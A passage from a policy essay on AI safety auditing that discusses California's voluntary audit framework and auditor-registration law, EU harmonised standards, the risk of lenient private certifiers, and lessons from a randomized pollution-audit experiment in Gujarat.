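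*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Because the law covers AI systems in general, the robot's developer could hire a verifier, but it would gain only limited legal protection.

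From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company during its audit. They must also report what they couldn't examine, which would help readers interpret a pass. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

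Many of the tests in the four checks have no such standard yet. At a hearing on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. The objection has some merit, because customers may mistake registration for approval even though the law requires a notice saying that it isn't. But waiting for complete standards would delay the independence rules for auditors, which don't depend on the test used.

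In the EU, developers who follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard on data quality for Article 10 was still unfinished in July 2026. Once such a standard has legal weight, changing it takes time, so it would be better to put the claims and reporting rules in the standard and leave individual tests to a document that experts can revise more often.

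MLex (2026) links the California laws to incidents with OpenAI's agents and expects more audit rules. A later law could require the procedure above by mandating version numbers, expiry dates and a public reason for every change, without naming any tests.

### Certifiers that compete for customers

If several private certifiers can choose their own tests, they may compete by being lenient. A developer that selects and pays its certifier will tend to prefer one likely to approve its product. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, and California's agency has to consider whether a verifier refuses such payments, but a strict certifier can still lose next year's contract.

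Supporters of private certification can reply that competition also improves tests. A certifier that finds a better way to detect faulty graders can use it immediately, whereas a state agency may need years to approve one method for everybody. California can also suspend or end a verifier's designation if, for example, the verifier fails to follow appropriate standards or has a conflict of interest. An audit under SB 813 gives developers little legal protection, so they have less reason to look for an easy audit than they would if a certificate shielded them from lawsuits.

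Some of the best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't establish how much each one contributed.

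Random assignment would be difficult for frontier AI at present because few organisations can do the work and some have ties to the developers. Rechecking is more practical. A second team could repeat a small part of each evaluation with private test items, and the agency could compare how often different certifiers miss the same planted faults.
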